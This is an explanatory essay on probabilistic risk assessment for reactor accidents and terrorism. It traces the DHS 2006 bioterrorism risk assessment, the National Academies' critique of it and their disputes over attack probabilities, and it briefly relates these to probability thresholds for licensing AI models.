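# Critiques of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism and nuclear sabotage, and their meaning for AI licensing thresholds

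## How risk is calculated for accidents, and what changes when the cause is an attacker

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail and how much harm the failures will do. An analyst lists the scenarios that end in harm, gives each a probability and a consequence, and combines them into a measure of risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, dates the first full-scope use of the method to the reactor safety study WASH-1400 in October 1975. Before 1979 the agency used probabilities only in a few parts of its licensing work, such as judging whether floods, tornadoes or passing aircraft made a site unsuitable. Both major investigations of the Three Mile Island accident that year recommended wider use of PRA, and in a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995) the NRC committed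 to using it more wherever methods and data allowed.

Terrorism and sabotage raise a harder problem, because someone chooses the event. US agencies disagree on whether a probability can describe that choice. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned probabilities to bioterrorist attacks, while the NRC has long declined to do so for reactor sabotage. The disagreement now matters for AI, because a rule that licenses AI models only if their probability of catastrophe is below a stated limit has to count catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

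### Scenarios, probabilities and consequences

Most of the field works from a definition by two engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the full set of these triplets:

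R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst, still builds on this definition.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. The common shorthand, probability times consequence, can give very different hazards the same score. A one in a million chance each year of killing 10,000 people and a one in 100 chance of killing one person both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. When the curves for two designs cross, neither design is simply the riskier one. A limit of "one in 10,000 per year" is therefore incomplete without the level of damage it covers. Kaplan and Garrick also doubted that any risk is acceptable on its own. In their view, a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no safer option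 offers the same benefits.

### A worked accident

Serious accidents are rare, so analysts seldom have a direct count of them and break each accident into steps that happen often enough to study. They usually do this with an event tree, a diagram that shows the steps in order and gives each one a probability.

A hypothetical industrial plant has a vessel that needs constant cooling. The numbers here are illustrative. A cooling pipe breaks about once in 100 years, a frequency of 0.01 per year. The main emergency pump should then start, but fails to 2% of the time. If it fails, a backup pump should take over, but that fails 5% of the time. If both pumps fail, the vessel overheats, and an outer building should contain the release, but it leaks in one case out of ten.

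| What happens after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump works | 0.01 × 0.98 | 0.0098 | 0 | 0 |
| Main pump fails, backup works | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.95 | 0.00019 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pumps fail, building holds | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.000009 | 1 | 0.000009 |
| Both pumps fail, building leaks | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.000001 | 500 | 0.0005 |

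The expected harm is about 0.0005 deaths a year, or one death in roughly 2,000 years. The rarest path supplies 98% of it.

A real assessment has thousands of such paths. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts compute the failure probability of each system with a fault tree, which traces the combinations of broken parts that would disable it. They separately estimate three levels of result: how often the reactor core suffers damage, how much radioactive material escapes, and what harm it does. Uncertainty grows from one level to the next because pumps behave more predictably than the wind that spreads the material.

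The table's 5% for the backup pump is its chance of failing *given that the main pump has already failed*. If a flood in the pump room could stop both, that figure might be 50%, and the two worst outcomes would become ten times as frequent. NRC analysts therefore look hard for any single cause that can disable several components together. An attacker can cause such joint failures deliberately. Norman Rasmussen, who directed WASH-1400, had pointed out by 1976 that the study treated failures as basically random, and that for deliberate human action "such an assumption is surely not valid".

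### Where accident probabilities come from

Analysts can draw numbers like these from reactor operating records, which Idaho National Laboratory collects and checks for the NRC. The records include counts of the events that start accidents (St. Germain, 2014, *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*). One plant's own record is usually too short to settle a frequency, so Kaplan and Garrick showed how to pool it with others. In their example of a turbine trip, an automatic shutdown of the turbine, the analyst forms a first estimate from the design and from similar plants. The analyst then revises it with the plant's own history by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If experience elsewhere is equivalent to three trips in ten years, and this plant has run for five years without one, the estimate drops from 0.3 trips a year to 3/15, or 0.2, with the standard choice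 of starting distribution.

The same rule gives some information about scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of WASH-1400 had objected that any list of scenarios is finite, while the number of possible scenarios is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and treating the absence of such accidents as evidence about their rate. Suppose plants have run for a combined 1,000 years without an unlisted accident. If the true rate were one in 100 years, the probability of that record would be about one in 22,000. If the rate were one in 10,000 years, the probability would be about nine in ten. The record therefore rules out frequent unlisted accidents but not rare ones.

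The evidence for natural hazards comes from weather and geology. Hydrologists state the flood threat as an annual exceedance probability, the chance that a river's flow passes a given level in any one year. River records often cover only 50 to 100 years, far too short a period to estimate a 1,000-year flood, so hydrologists also use the traces that older floods left in the landscape. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), an expert committee rated the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art. Those models were based on extensive data and had been checked over decades.

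Accident estimates are still imprecise. The National Research Council committee noted that an uncertainty factor of 3 to 10 or more is common even in mature assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of PRA, points to Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The original calculations made an accident about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah; later ones made it twice as likely. Most of the original gap presumably came from the modelling. Data can also be thin for risks other than terrorism. The 2010 committee's example was an earthquake that breaches the levees of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin delta and cuts off much of Los Angeles's water, for which no adequate record exists.

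Publishing a risk assessment does not change the physical causes of accidents, which is a better contrast with attacks. Metal corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone has published a report on it. If the plant's owners read the assessment and buy a third pump, the analyst can rework the table with some confidence, because the pipe will still break about once a century. People do respond to protection, as flood analysts know. A better levee attracts building behind it, which raises the damage when a flood comes over the top, but it does not make the storm more likely.

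Attackers can respond to the analysis itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, so the ranking is no longer correct. The best way to divide a limited budget among sites also depends on the kind of risk. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defender facing chance events should concentrate on the priority sites where spending has the most effect, while one facing an adversary should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

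### Frequency and degree of belief

People who argue about attack probabilities often mean different things by "probability". Some mean a long-run frequency, such as how often a pipe breaks over many years of operation. Others mean a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick thought both schools were right, but about different ideas. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for the state of knowledge.

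To show that a degree of belief can have an exact meaning, they used a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Before a blind draw, anyone can consider how confident they are that the number will be 632 or less. That confidence is what a probability of 0.632 means, and a person who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow has the same confidence about a race that will happen once. A degree of belief can also be about a frequency. An engineer who does not know how often a pipe breaks can say she is 90% sure that it breaks less than once in 50 years.

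A kind of attack that nobody has tried has no observed frequency, so its probability is undefined if probabilities can only be frequencies. If probability is instead a degree of belief, an analyst can always assign a number, and Kaplan and Garrick held that probability is meant for exactly those situations where data are scarce. This seems a good answer to the complaint that terrorism data are too sparse.

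It does not answer two other complaints, one of which is that the estimates cannot be checked. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred. Taken strictly, that would also rule out validating estimates for reactor accidents that have never happened, although engineers can at least test a reactor's pumps and valves one by one. JASON itself recommended working on smaller, testable pieces of the problem.

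The other complaint is that the probability expresses only the defender's knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, argued that two rational observers with the same evidence must assign the same probabilities. Brown and Cox accept that experts can be well calibrated and unbiased, but reply that the attacker does not have the same evidence. The attacker may have researched the options further and will act on the results. A defender's estimate can therefore be an accurate summary of what the defender knows and still be a poor guide to what will happen. Earthquake estimates do not have this problem because there is no adversary gathering information.

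### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts usually write risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reviewing more than 60 works on the subject, found the literature still organised around these terms. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, gave them exact definitions in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005):

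- Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. It is the same thing as the attack probability.
- Vulnerability is the probability that damage results, given that the attack occurs.
- Consequence is the expected damage, given an attack that succeeds in causing some.

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the expected harm over the period. If the threat to a building is 0.02 per year, its vulnerability 0.3 and the consequence 50 deaths, the risk is 0.3 deaths a year. Leaving out the threat gives the conditional risk, the expected harm if someone attempts an attack, which here is 15 deaths. Suppose analysts agree on those 15 deaths but place the threat anywhere between 0.001 and 0.1 per year. Their risk estimates then range from 0.015 to 1.5 deaths a year, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from the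 threat.

In the accident tree, threat corresponds to the pipe-break frequency, vulnerability to the chain of pump and building failures, and consequence to the column of deaths. Flood analysts use the same formula, with the annual exceedance probability as the threat. Vulnerability and consequence carry over to attacks fairly well, because an engineer who can calculate what wind or ground-shaking does to a structure can calculate what a blast does to it. Threat carries over less well, because attacks lack the long record behind a flood or pipe-break frequency, and their likelihood can depend on what the defender does. The RAND team judged threat to be probably the largest source of uncertainty. Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who support the use of attack probabilities, called them "by far the hardest to assess" in a May 2008 note for DHS.

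The loss of independence is the more awkward of the two because it affects the rest of the formula. If the owner of the building halves its vulnerability from 0.3 to 0.15 and the threat stays fixed, the risk falls by half. If the attacker instead moves to a similar building next door, the total risk does not change, and if the attacker gives up, it falls by much more than half. The 2010 National Research Council committee made both points and concluded that the simple product is not an adequate tool for calculating terrorism risk. It allowed that analysts could in principle multiply properly conditional probabilities. The mistake is to hold one factor fixed while changing another. Brown and Cox observe that even vulnerability depends partly on the attacker's decisions, since a patient attacker who waits for a favourable day will succeed more often than an impatient one facing the same defences.

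This difficulty has led to four views of the threat term. Ezell and von Winterfeldt, like the DHS analysts who built the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, would estimate attack probabilities from intelligence and expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists, and revise them when defences change. The National Research Council committee that reviewed that assessment in 2008 would derive them from the attacker's goals and options, so that the probability of a choice is "an output of analysis, not an input". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses to quantify them for reactor sabotage. Others, like the RAND team, would choose defences that avoid the worst errors across many possible futures, without relying on any single attack probability.

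## The case for estimating attack probabilities: the 2006 bioterrorism assessment and its defenders

DHS began estimating attack probabilities because the government had to choose where to spend its biodefence money. Funding for bioterrorism research at the Department of Health and Human Services had grown thirty-fold, and the government was also buying vaccines, medicines and detection equipment. In *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), the public version of his directive HSPD-10, President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the biological weapons threat to guide priorities among these investments, and a periodic senior-level review of gaps in the country's defences. DHS became responsible for both.

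Earlier assessments mostly left out the likelihood of attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), they concentrated on vulnerabilities and worst cases and gave little or no weight to what real adversaries wanted or could do. The Center, a Washington policy group, found this understandable given how scarce intelligence was, but thought worst cases alone make for poor policy. Suppose two agents are equally deadly, but several groups have shown interest in one and nobody has in the other. A planner who ranks by conditional risk will give both the same priority. To separate them, the planner needs some estimate of how likely each attack is.

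The White House acknowledged in the same directive that intelligence about such attacks would be hard to get. Much of the relevant technology has civilian uses, and adversaries would probably hide what they were doing.

### From a reactor tree to an attack tree

The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, built the model for DHS, and the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA) was complete by the end of January 2006. It covered 28 biological agents, 27 natural and one engineered, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). DHS then asked the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, to review the method. The Academies committee conducting the review first met in August 2006.

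Richard Denning of Battelle opened that meeting with a briefing on the method, which DHS later released. He told the committee that translating the event-tree approach from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward". Bioterrorism, like a severe reactor accident, leaves too few records for ordinary statistics. Battelle kept Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, their risk curve, and the reactor analysts' distinction between natural variability and lack of knowledge, but dropped the fault trees.

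The BTRA tree starts with the frequency of initiation, which is how often a group takes an action that begins the process leading to a release. This takes the place of the broken pipe in the accident tree. The group then chooses a target, an agent and a mode of attack, and the next steps are acquisition, production, transport and the attack itself. At four points the attackers may be caught or, at the acquisition stage, fail for technical reasons. These points correspond to the pumps and the containment building in the accident tree. The last two of the 17 steps are possible repeat attacks and whether anyone detects the event.

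Battelle used four generic categories of attacker (international groups, state-supported groups, domestic groups, and individuals or small groups) and eight generic categories of target, rather than trying to predict what any named organisation would do. Even so, the tree for a single biological agent could have more than 35 million paths. Most ended in interdiction or had no chance of happening, which left about 870,000 that needed a consequence estimate.

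The tree allowed for mistakes by the simulated attackers and reactions by the defenders. Battelle removed combinations of target and agent that it thought inconceivable, but it left in poor choices and gave them a high probability of failure. After a successful first attack, the model multiplied the attackers' chance of getting past the authorities again by about 0.7.

Separate models estimated deaths, illnesses and direct costs such as hospital care and decontamination. They included the spread of disease for the six contagious agents. DHS (2008) said in its technical reply to the Academies committee that the disease data came from more than 2,800 published articles. There was much less evidence about the attackers' choices.

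The National Research Council committee was fairly favourable in its *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007). It found that Battelle had mostly followed accepted practice in reactor and chemical safety, but doubted that fixed probabilities could represent attackers who adapt. In the committee's final report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), that doubt became one of the main reasons for telling DHS not to use the results.

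### Where the attack probabilities came from

Battelle estimated initiation frequencies from the international historical record, with additional input from intelligence agencies. It relied on expert elicitation for almost everything else about the attackers. A panel of 12 senior intelligence analysts supplied the intelligence inputs, and Parnell and colleagues report that dozens of biological weapons experts contributed to the assessment as a whole.

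For targets, Battelle derived relative probabilities by comparing the options in pairs. For agents it combined two sources. The intelligence analysts produced a rough ranking, mainly by how familiar each agent was, and Battelle scored the agents on ease of acquisition, lethality and stability. The formula was:

selection probability = (analysts' judgment)^0.6 × (agent characteristics)^0.4

Suppose the analysts think one agent is twice as likely to be chosen as another, while Battelle's score favours the second by the same factor. The formula then makes the analysts' favourite 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 ≈ 1.15 times as likely as the other. A reader who sees only the final probability cannot tell this strong disagreement from a case where both sources were nearly indifferent.

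Lethality was one of Battelle's criteria, so the numbers reflected something about what an attacker might want. DHS also reported that the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision processes before giving their probabilities, so in its view the estimates already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. The analysts also had some evidence from their knowledge of what terrorist groups had actually done. The Academies committee wanted the attackers' reasoning modelled explicitly, so that others could inspect it and vary it.

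Parts of the elicitation were improvised. Battelle planned to ask experts how likely attackers were to choose option A and, if they did not choose A, how likely they were to choose B. The experts found this hard, so they gave probabilities for all the options together, and Battelle's statisticians converted these to conditional probabilities afterwards. The experts rarely gave enough information to show how unsure they were. When they did not, Battelle chose the widest spread that kept a single peak. This was cautious, but it means the width of the uncertainty bands came partly from a statistical convention.

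Battelle planned a more formal procedure for estimating terrorists' motives and capabilities in DHS's 2008 assessment. It was modelled on the one used in NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of severe reactor accidents. Experts would meet to share information and train in giving probabilities, then spend a week or two studying the question. At a second meeting, they would give separate judgments, see them displayed as distributions, and revise them after a discussion.

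### Results as shares of total risk

Battelle drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' distributions and calculated the risk with each set. This produced a family of risk curves for every agent, with uncertainty bands that DHS used to sort the agents into tiers. Citing the inherent uncertainties, DHS expressed each agent's risk relative to a total bioterrorism risk set to 100 or 1, rather than in deaths per year.

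Shares are much easier to defend than absolute numbers. In this illustration, organised groups attempt 0.02 attacks a year, choosing agent X 80% of the time and agent Y 20%. Individuals attempt 0.08 a year, choosing X 10% of the time and Y 90%. Counting failed attempts, X causes an average of 100 deaths per attempt and Y causes 20.

| Assumption about attempts | Deaths per year from X | Deaths per year from Y | Share of X | Share of Y |
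|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 2.4 | 1.52 | 61% | 39% |
| All attempts ten times rarer | 0.24 | 0.152 | 61% | 39% |
| Only groups' attempts ten times rarer | 0.96 | 1.45 | 40% | 60% |

If the analysts have overestimated every attacker's activity tenfold, the ranking and the shares are still correct. Similarly, in the BTRA, Battelle used a wrong formula for repeat attacks that roughly doubled the absolute risk, but the reported shares did not change because it applied the formula to all the agents alike. This holds only for errors that affect everything equally. In the last row, the analysts have misjudged one kind of attacker, and the order of the two agents reverses.

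According to DHS, James Petro, who dealt with the BTRA at the White House Homeland Security Council, told the Academies committee that he was satisfied with the product and found the relative priorities useful. Other agencies wanted the results to help them choose medical countermeasures or identify gaps in intelligence and science. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later reported that laboratory work had updated the BTRA's data on eight biological agents since 2010.

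To check the ranking, DHS had also run a simpler analysis that scored the agents against several criteria without the large event tree. It confirmed 75 to 80% of the BTRA's priorities. This is reassuring about the event tree, since its 35 million paths evidently led to priorities broadly similar to those from a much cruder method. It is weaker evidence that the BTRA judged attackers correctly, because both methods could be wrong about what terrorists will choose.

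Dividing by the total also hid how large the total was. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that the results did not indicate how worried the country should be about bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or with natural disease. A regulator applying a licensing limit of one in 10,000 per year would also need the annual figures that DHS chose not to present, because an agent's 61% share cannot be compared with such a limit.

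### Baselines and reassessment

In their May 2008 note for DHS, the risk analysts Ezell and von Winterfeldt replied to the general objection that an attack probability changes whenever the defender does something. They agreed that it does, but argued that every probability is conditional on something and that analysts should state the condition and proceed with the estimate. An analyst first estimates the probabilities given present defences and the attackers' present motives and capabilities, then estimates them again when someone proposes a new defence. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and the conditioning that engineers do. A pump's failure rate, for example, is conditional on how the plant maintains it.

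Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of attack has a probability of 0.02 a year and would kill 100 people, while another has a probability of 0.01 and would kill 80. The expected loss is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 deaths a year. A new defence would halve the deaths from the first attack. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected loss falls to 1.8. The analysts then consult their experts again, who expect some attackers to switch to the second attack and revise the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.02. The expected loss is now 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, so the defence saves 0.7 lives a year instead of 1.0.

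Ezell and von Winterfeldt could point to a study that worked this way. In 2006 von Winterfeldt and Terrence O'Sullivan analysed whether to protect commercial airliners against missiles, and allowed for the strong deterrent effect they expected the protection to have. They used decision trees, which show the defender's options alongside the uncertain events, so each option can have its own attack probabilities.

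I think this is the best part of the defenders' case, and it answers the claim that PRA must treat an attacker like the weather.

This takes a lot of work, though. Ten possible defences, each of which the government can adopt or not, give 1,024 combinations, and no panel of analysts can assess the attackers' response to each of them. The BTRA had a single set of elicited probabilities, so someone comparing defences would have needed either a new elicitation or an assumption that the attackers would not react. An engineer can test a new pump after installing it, but an analyst who has assumed a new defence can usually only ask the experts again, and Brown and Cox would add that the attackers know more than those experts do.

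### Relative judgments

Ezell and von Winterfeldt thought that rankings and ratios of attack probabilities were easier to judge than absolute values. Few people could say how likely a given group is to carry out a radiological attack in the United States within ten years, but many would agree that such an attack is more likely than one with a nuclear device, because it is easier.

Battelle built this idea into the elicitation tool for 2008. In its demonstration, an expert considers four options and judges the second to be 25% less likely than the first, the third 50% less likely and the fourth 75% less likely. Dividing the relative weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 by their sum, 2.5, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expert never has to produce an absolute number. The expert then indicates how sure they are, for instance by judging whether the true probability of the first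 option is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.6 as outside that range.

These four probabilities add up to one because they are conditional on someone making an attempt. An analyst who wants an annual risk still has to multiply them by the initiation frequency, which is how often attempts happen. There is no easier comparison to help estimate that frequency, except perhaps with another kind of attack whose frequency is better known. The relative probabilities may be all the government needs to divide a fixed budget among agents.

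The event tree is meant to help with the same difficulty by letting experts judge one step at a time. Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended event trees mainly for a baseline, to divide a very large set of possible attacks into manageable parts. They wanted game theory, decision trees and simulations of interacting agents used alongside them.

### Other users of attack probabilities

Researchers outside DHS also supported the approach. In 2004, John Garrick, co-author of the 1981 definition of risk, and ten colleagues argued that analysts should use PRA for terrorism, including to estimate the probability of attack. Henry Willis at RAND used attack probabilities in his work on dividing security money among places, but his support was more qualified because his team did not want defences to rest on any single estimate.

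Insurers had a commercial reason to estimate attack probabilities, since any premium for terrorism cover implies a view of the risk, even if no one writes the probability down. Ezell and von Winterfeldt described how Risk Management Solutions, a firm that builds risk models for insurers, divided possible attacks by target, weapon and means of delivery, and used expert judgment to give each part a relative probability. It had used the same approach for natural disasters. Two other firms, ABS and AIR, did something similar.

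The insurers' practice shows that people with money at stake find the numbers usable, but not that the numbers are accurate, since a firm can go for years without a large attack and learn little about whether it charged the right price. Insurers can also protect themselves from a bad estimate by limiting how much cover they sell in one place, which a government responsible for the whole country cannot do.

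Ezell and von Winterfeldt then defended the assessment in a journal paper, *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (2009), which answered the commentary by Parnell and colleagues, all of whom had sat on the Academies committee. Ezell and colleagues, including Steven Bennett, who had managed the BTRA for DHS, followed with a longer paper, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). It repeated the claim about conditional probabilities and proposed expected consequences as a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk.

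### The poll of seven experts

DHS also wanted to know whether other specialists agreed with the Academies committee, so after receiving the committee's draft in early 2008 it commissioned the note from Ezell and von Winterfeldt and a poll of seven prominent risk and decision analysts: Vicki Bier, John Garrick, Yacov Haimes, Ralph Keeney, Robin Keller, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Henry Willis. Ezell and von Winterfeldt reported the result in a letter to the president of the National Academy of Sciences on 21 May 2008. Five of the analysts agreed that PRA and event trees are useful tools for analysing terrorism risk. The other two, Bier and Haimes, had reservations about using PRA exclusively and wanted other methods added to it. On this account, none of the seven wanted to replace probabilistic analysis.

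The poll is good evidence that the field had not rejected PRA for terrorism, but much weaker evidence for the BTRA. The experts did not necessarily know the BTRA, so they answered about PRA and event trees in general. The letter explicitly did not address how DHS had handled its experts' judgments or whether DHS could separate attack probabilities from consequences. It summarised the answers in two sentences and did not reproduce the questions.

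The seven were not a neutral sample either. Garrick, Paté-Cornell and Willis had published work that the note cites in support of its position. Keeney had written with von Winterfeldt, and Haimes with Ezell. Von Winterfeldt directed a DHS-sponsored university centre that had reviewed the BTRA's method and was helping Battelle improve its elicitation. Such connections are normal in a small specialist field, but DHS was choosing whom to ask in a dispute about its own work.

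The wording matters more than the sample. Ezell and von Winterfeldt defined PRA broadly, as any probabilistic approach that uses tools such as event trees, fault trees, decision trees or influence diagrams (maps of how decisions and uncertain events affect one another). One of the alternatives the Academies committee proposed was itself a decision tree, which assigned probabilities to uncertain events and worked out the attacker's choices from the attacker's goals. An expert could therefore agree with the note's definition of PRA and still think that DHS should have built the committee's model.

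## The case for deriving attack probabilities from the attacker's goals: the National Academies' critique

DHS had asked the National Research Council committee whether the assessment should use any newer way of handling large uncertainties, such as fuzzy logic. The committee answered in its final report that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed. But it objected to asking experts how probable a terrorist's decision is and feeding the answer into the model. It wanted analysts to describe the attacker's goals, resources and options, and then calculate which attack serves those goals best.

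Gregory Parnell, who taught systems engineering at West Point, chaired the 13-member committee. It made 13 recommendations, and DHS wrote a long technical reply to the draft. Several of their disputes are minor, but the main one is about what the probability of an attack should be derived from.

### Decisions and random events

A Battelle slide from the committee's first meeting used "event tree" and "decision tree" as synonyms. In *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the third chapter of the National Research Council's final report, the committee called the difference "fundamental, not semantic". Every branch of an event tree is a random outcome with a probability. In a decision tree, some branches are choices, and whoever controls a choice takes the branch that best serves their objective. The BTRA was entirely an event tree, so it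 treated the terrorists' choice of agent as a random outcome, like the failure of a pump.

In the committee's example, scientists learn something that completely changes the estimated effect of one agent. An attacker who heard about it would reconsider using that agent, but in the BTRA the probability of choosing it would stay the same, because the model did not connect that probability to the agent's estimated effect.

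DHS's defence, that the intelligence analysts had already weighed the attackers' aims, had some support on the committee. According to DHS, the committee member Stephen Pollock said at a meeting in February 2007 that an analyst could well have worked through the attacker's reasoning and expressed it as one overall probability. The committee still concluded that it had seen no evidence of analysis at that level. Both accounts can be true, because an analyst may think hard about an attacker's aims and still record only a number, such as 0.3, that nobody can recalculate when the facts change.

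The committee called the *exclusive* use of subjective probabilities inappropriate for terrorist decisions, a narrower criticism than the one it is known for. It recommended using decision models in addition to event trees. It also accepted that experts can assess an adversary's decisions, but only if they condition each estimate on the threats, resources and technology involved, which it thought a daunting task.

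In their 2008 commentary, Parnell and colleagues also drew on the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts asked beforehand would have assigned small probabilities to both the choice of target and the choice of weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant.

This argument is weaker than the others. In a tree with hundreds of thousands of paths, most paths must have a tiny probability, but their contributions add up when the analyst sums over them. The problem is how the experts spread the probability. Suppose attackers will find and use the most harmful of 1,000 possible attacks, but the experts cannot tell which one that is and give each a probability of one in 1,000. The tree then yields the average harm of all 1,000 attacks, although the country faces the worst of them.

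### Two verdicts on the same assessment

The committee's interim report was much milder than its final one. After one two-day meeting, the National Research Council committee called the method "adequate but incomplete" and encouraged DHS to build on it. In the final report, the committee advised DHS not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive threats, and not to base any decision on the BTRA until DHS had corrected the deficiencies under the supervision of an independent technical panel. The committee thought the ranking of agents was probably skewed by an amount nobody could assess.

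DHS objected strongly to the change. The committee explained that it had written the interim report from briefings alone and had seen the full BTRA report only afterwards. DHS replied, citing its security records, that it had sent copies of the BTRA report to Parnell, committee member Gerald Brown and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006, and that both men had been given time to read it in Ohio two weeks earlier. DHS dated the interim report to early 2007, which would have given the committee three months with the full report, but the committee dated the electronic release to November 2006, a few weeks after the copies were sent.

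The draft based its rejection on four recommendations in particular, which were to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, stop normalising the results, simplify the disease models, and count economic and environmental losses. The committee had already raised versions of nearly all of these in its interim report, where it doubted fixed probabilities, noted that normalising destroys information about the size of the risk, warned against too fine a level of detail, and asked for indirect economic costs to be included. DHS was therefore right that most of the grounds were old. But the committee had also warned that its conclusions might change, and a reviewer who knows of a weakness may well judge it more harshly after seeing how much of the analysis depends on it.

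DHS also complained that the draft gave only three sentences to the simpler analysis, which had confirmed most of the ranking and took up 58 pages of the BTRA report. The complaint is reasonable, particularly because the simpler method came from decision analysis, the field whose tools the committee was recommending. But the agreement between the two methods is little evidence of how attackers choose.

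The committee finished its deliberations in May 2007, and DHS received the draft for security review in January 2008. Banks (2008), a statistician on the committee, told an audience that year that the finished report had been waiting more than five months for DHS's signature. The report came out in September 2008.

### Single probabilities or ranges

For each step in the tree, Battelle had used a whole distribution over the probability, to show how unsure the experts were. The committee proved that this made no difference to the predicted harm. Let ξᵢ be the uncertain probability of outcome *i*, and fᵢ(x) the distribution of harm *x* if that outcome occurs. The overall distribution of harm is then

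f(x) = Σ E(ξᵢ) fᵢ(x)

where E(ξᵢ) is the mean of the expert's distribution. An expert who thinks the chance of stopping an attack is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 gives the same result as one who simply answers 0.4. The committee therefore told DHS to ask for single probabilities, which would reduce the data needed and speed up the calculation.

DHS answered that it included the ranges for its leaders, who would otherwise have trusted a strict ranking of the agents that the uncertainty bands showed to be unsound. The first figure in the BTRA's results was a family of risk curves, and 83 pages of analysis of the agents relied on such curves. DHS seems to be right on this point, because the mean is enough to predict the harm, but only the spread can show whether better intelligence might reverse the order of two agents.

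When a path has several steps, the proof also requires errors at different steps to be unrelated, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means only if they are. Battelle drew its probabilities independently, so this condition holds for the BTRA as built. But in reality, an expert who overrates a group's skill at one step will probably overrate it at the next.

### The size of the risk

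The committee illustrated its objection to normalising with an example. Suppose the United States invented a biological alarm as cheap as a smoke detector and taught people to shelter when it sounded, cutting the expected harm from every agent to a third. None of the normalised results in the BTRA would change. The committee added that it could not check or reproduce the results without the number DHS had divided by.

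DHS replied that it had explained the procedure at the first meeting, that its customers wanted relative risks, and that Pollock had exchanged emails with its statisticians about a better way to calculate them. It added that removing the normalisation would be a "push of a button".

The arithmetic is trivial, but the figure it produces depends on how often attackers make attempts, and the committee wanted DHS to delete that stage of the tree as "a distracting embellishment". Without it, the tree gives only a conditional risk, the harm to expect once someone has decided to attack. The committee said that decision makers need some sense of magnitude, not precise absolute levels. Its recommendations would have given them the magnitude of an attack but no estimate of how many attacks to expect in a year.

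### Repeat attacks and other alleged errors

The clearest mistake concerned attackers who strike again after a first success. If each further attack gets past the authorities with probability λ, the expected number of attacks before they are stopped is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 at λ = 0.9. The formula in the BTRA report was 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which gives about 1.25. Committee members noticed the mistake on a visit to Battelle in October 2006, because the formula gave 1.25 even at λ = 1, when the attacker is never stopped and the number of attacks should be infinite. Battelle's replacement, 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², is also wrong, giving 91 instead of 10 at λ = 0.9.

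The committee chose the value 0.9 only to illustrate the problem. DHS called the original value a typographical error with no effect on the reported shares. The shares would be completely unaffected only if the error was the same size for every agent. In the committee's diagram of the tree, the potential for repeat attacks depends on the type of terrorist group. Different groups may favour different agents, so the error could have slightly changed the shares.

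The committee thought that even a correct formula would be misguided. After a first attack the government would react, as it did after 11 September, and analysts would have to estimate every probability in the tree again.

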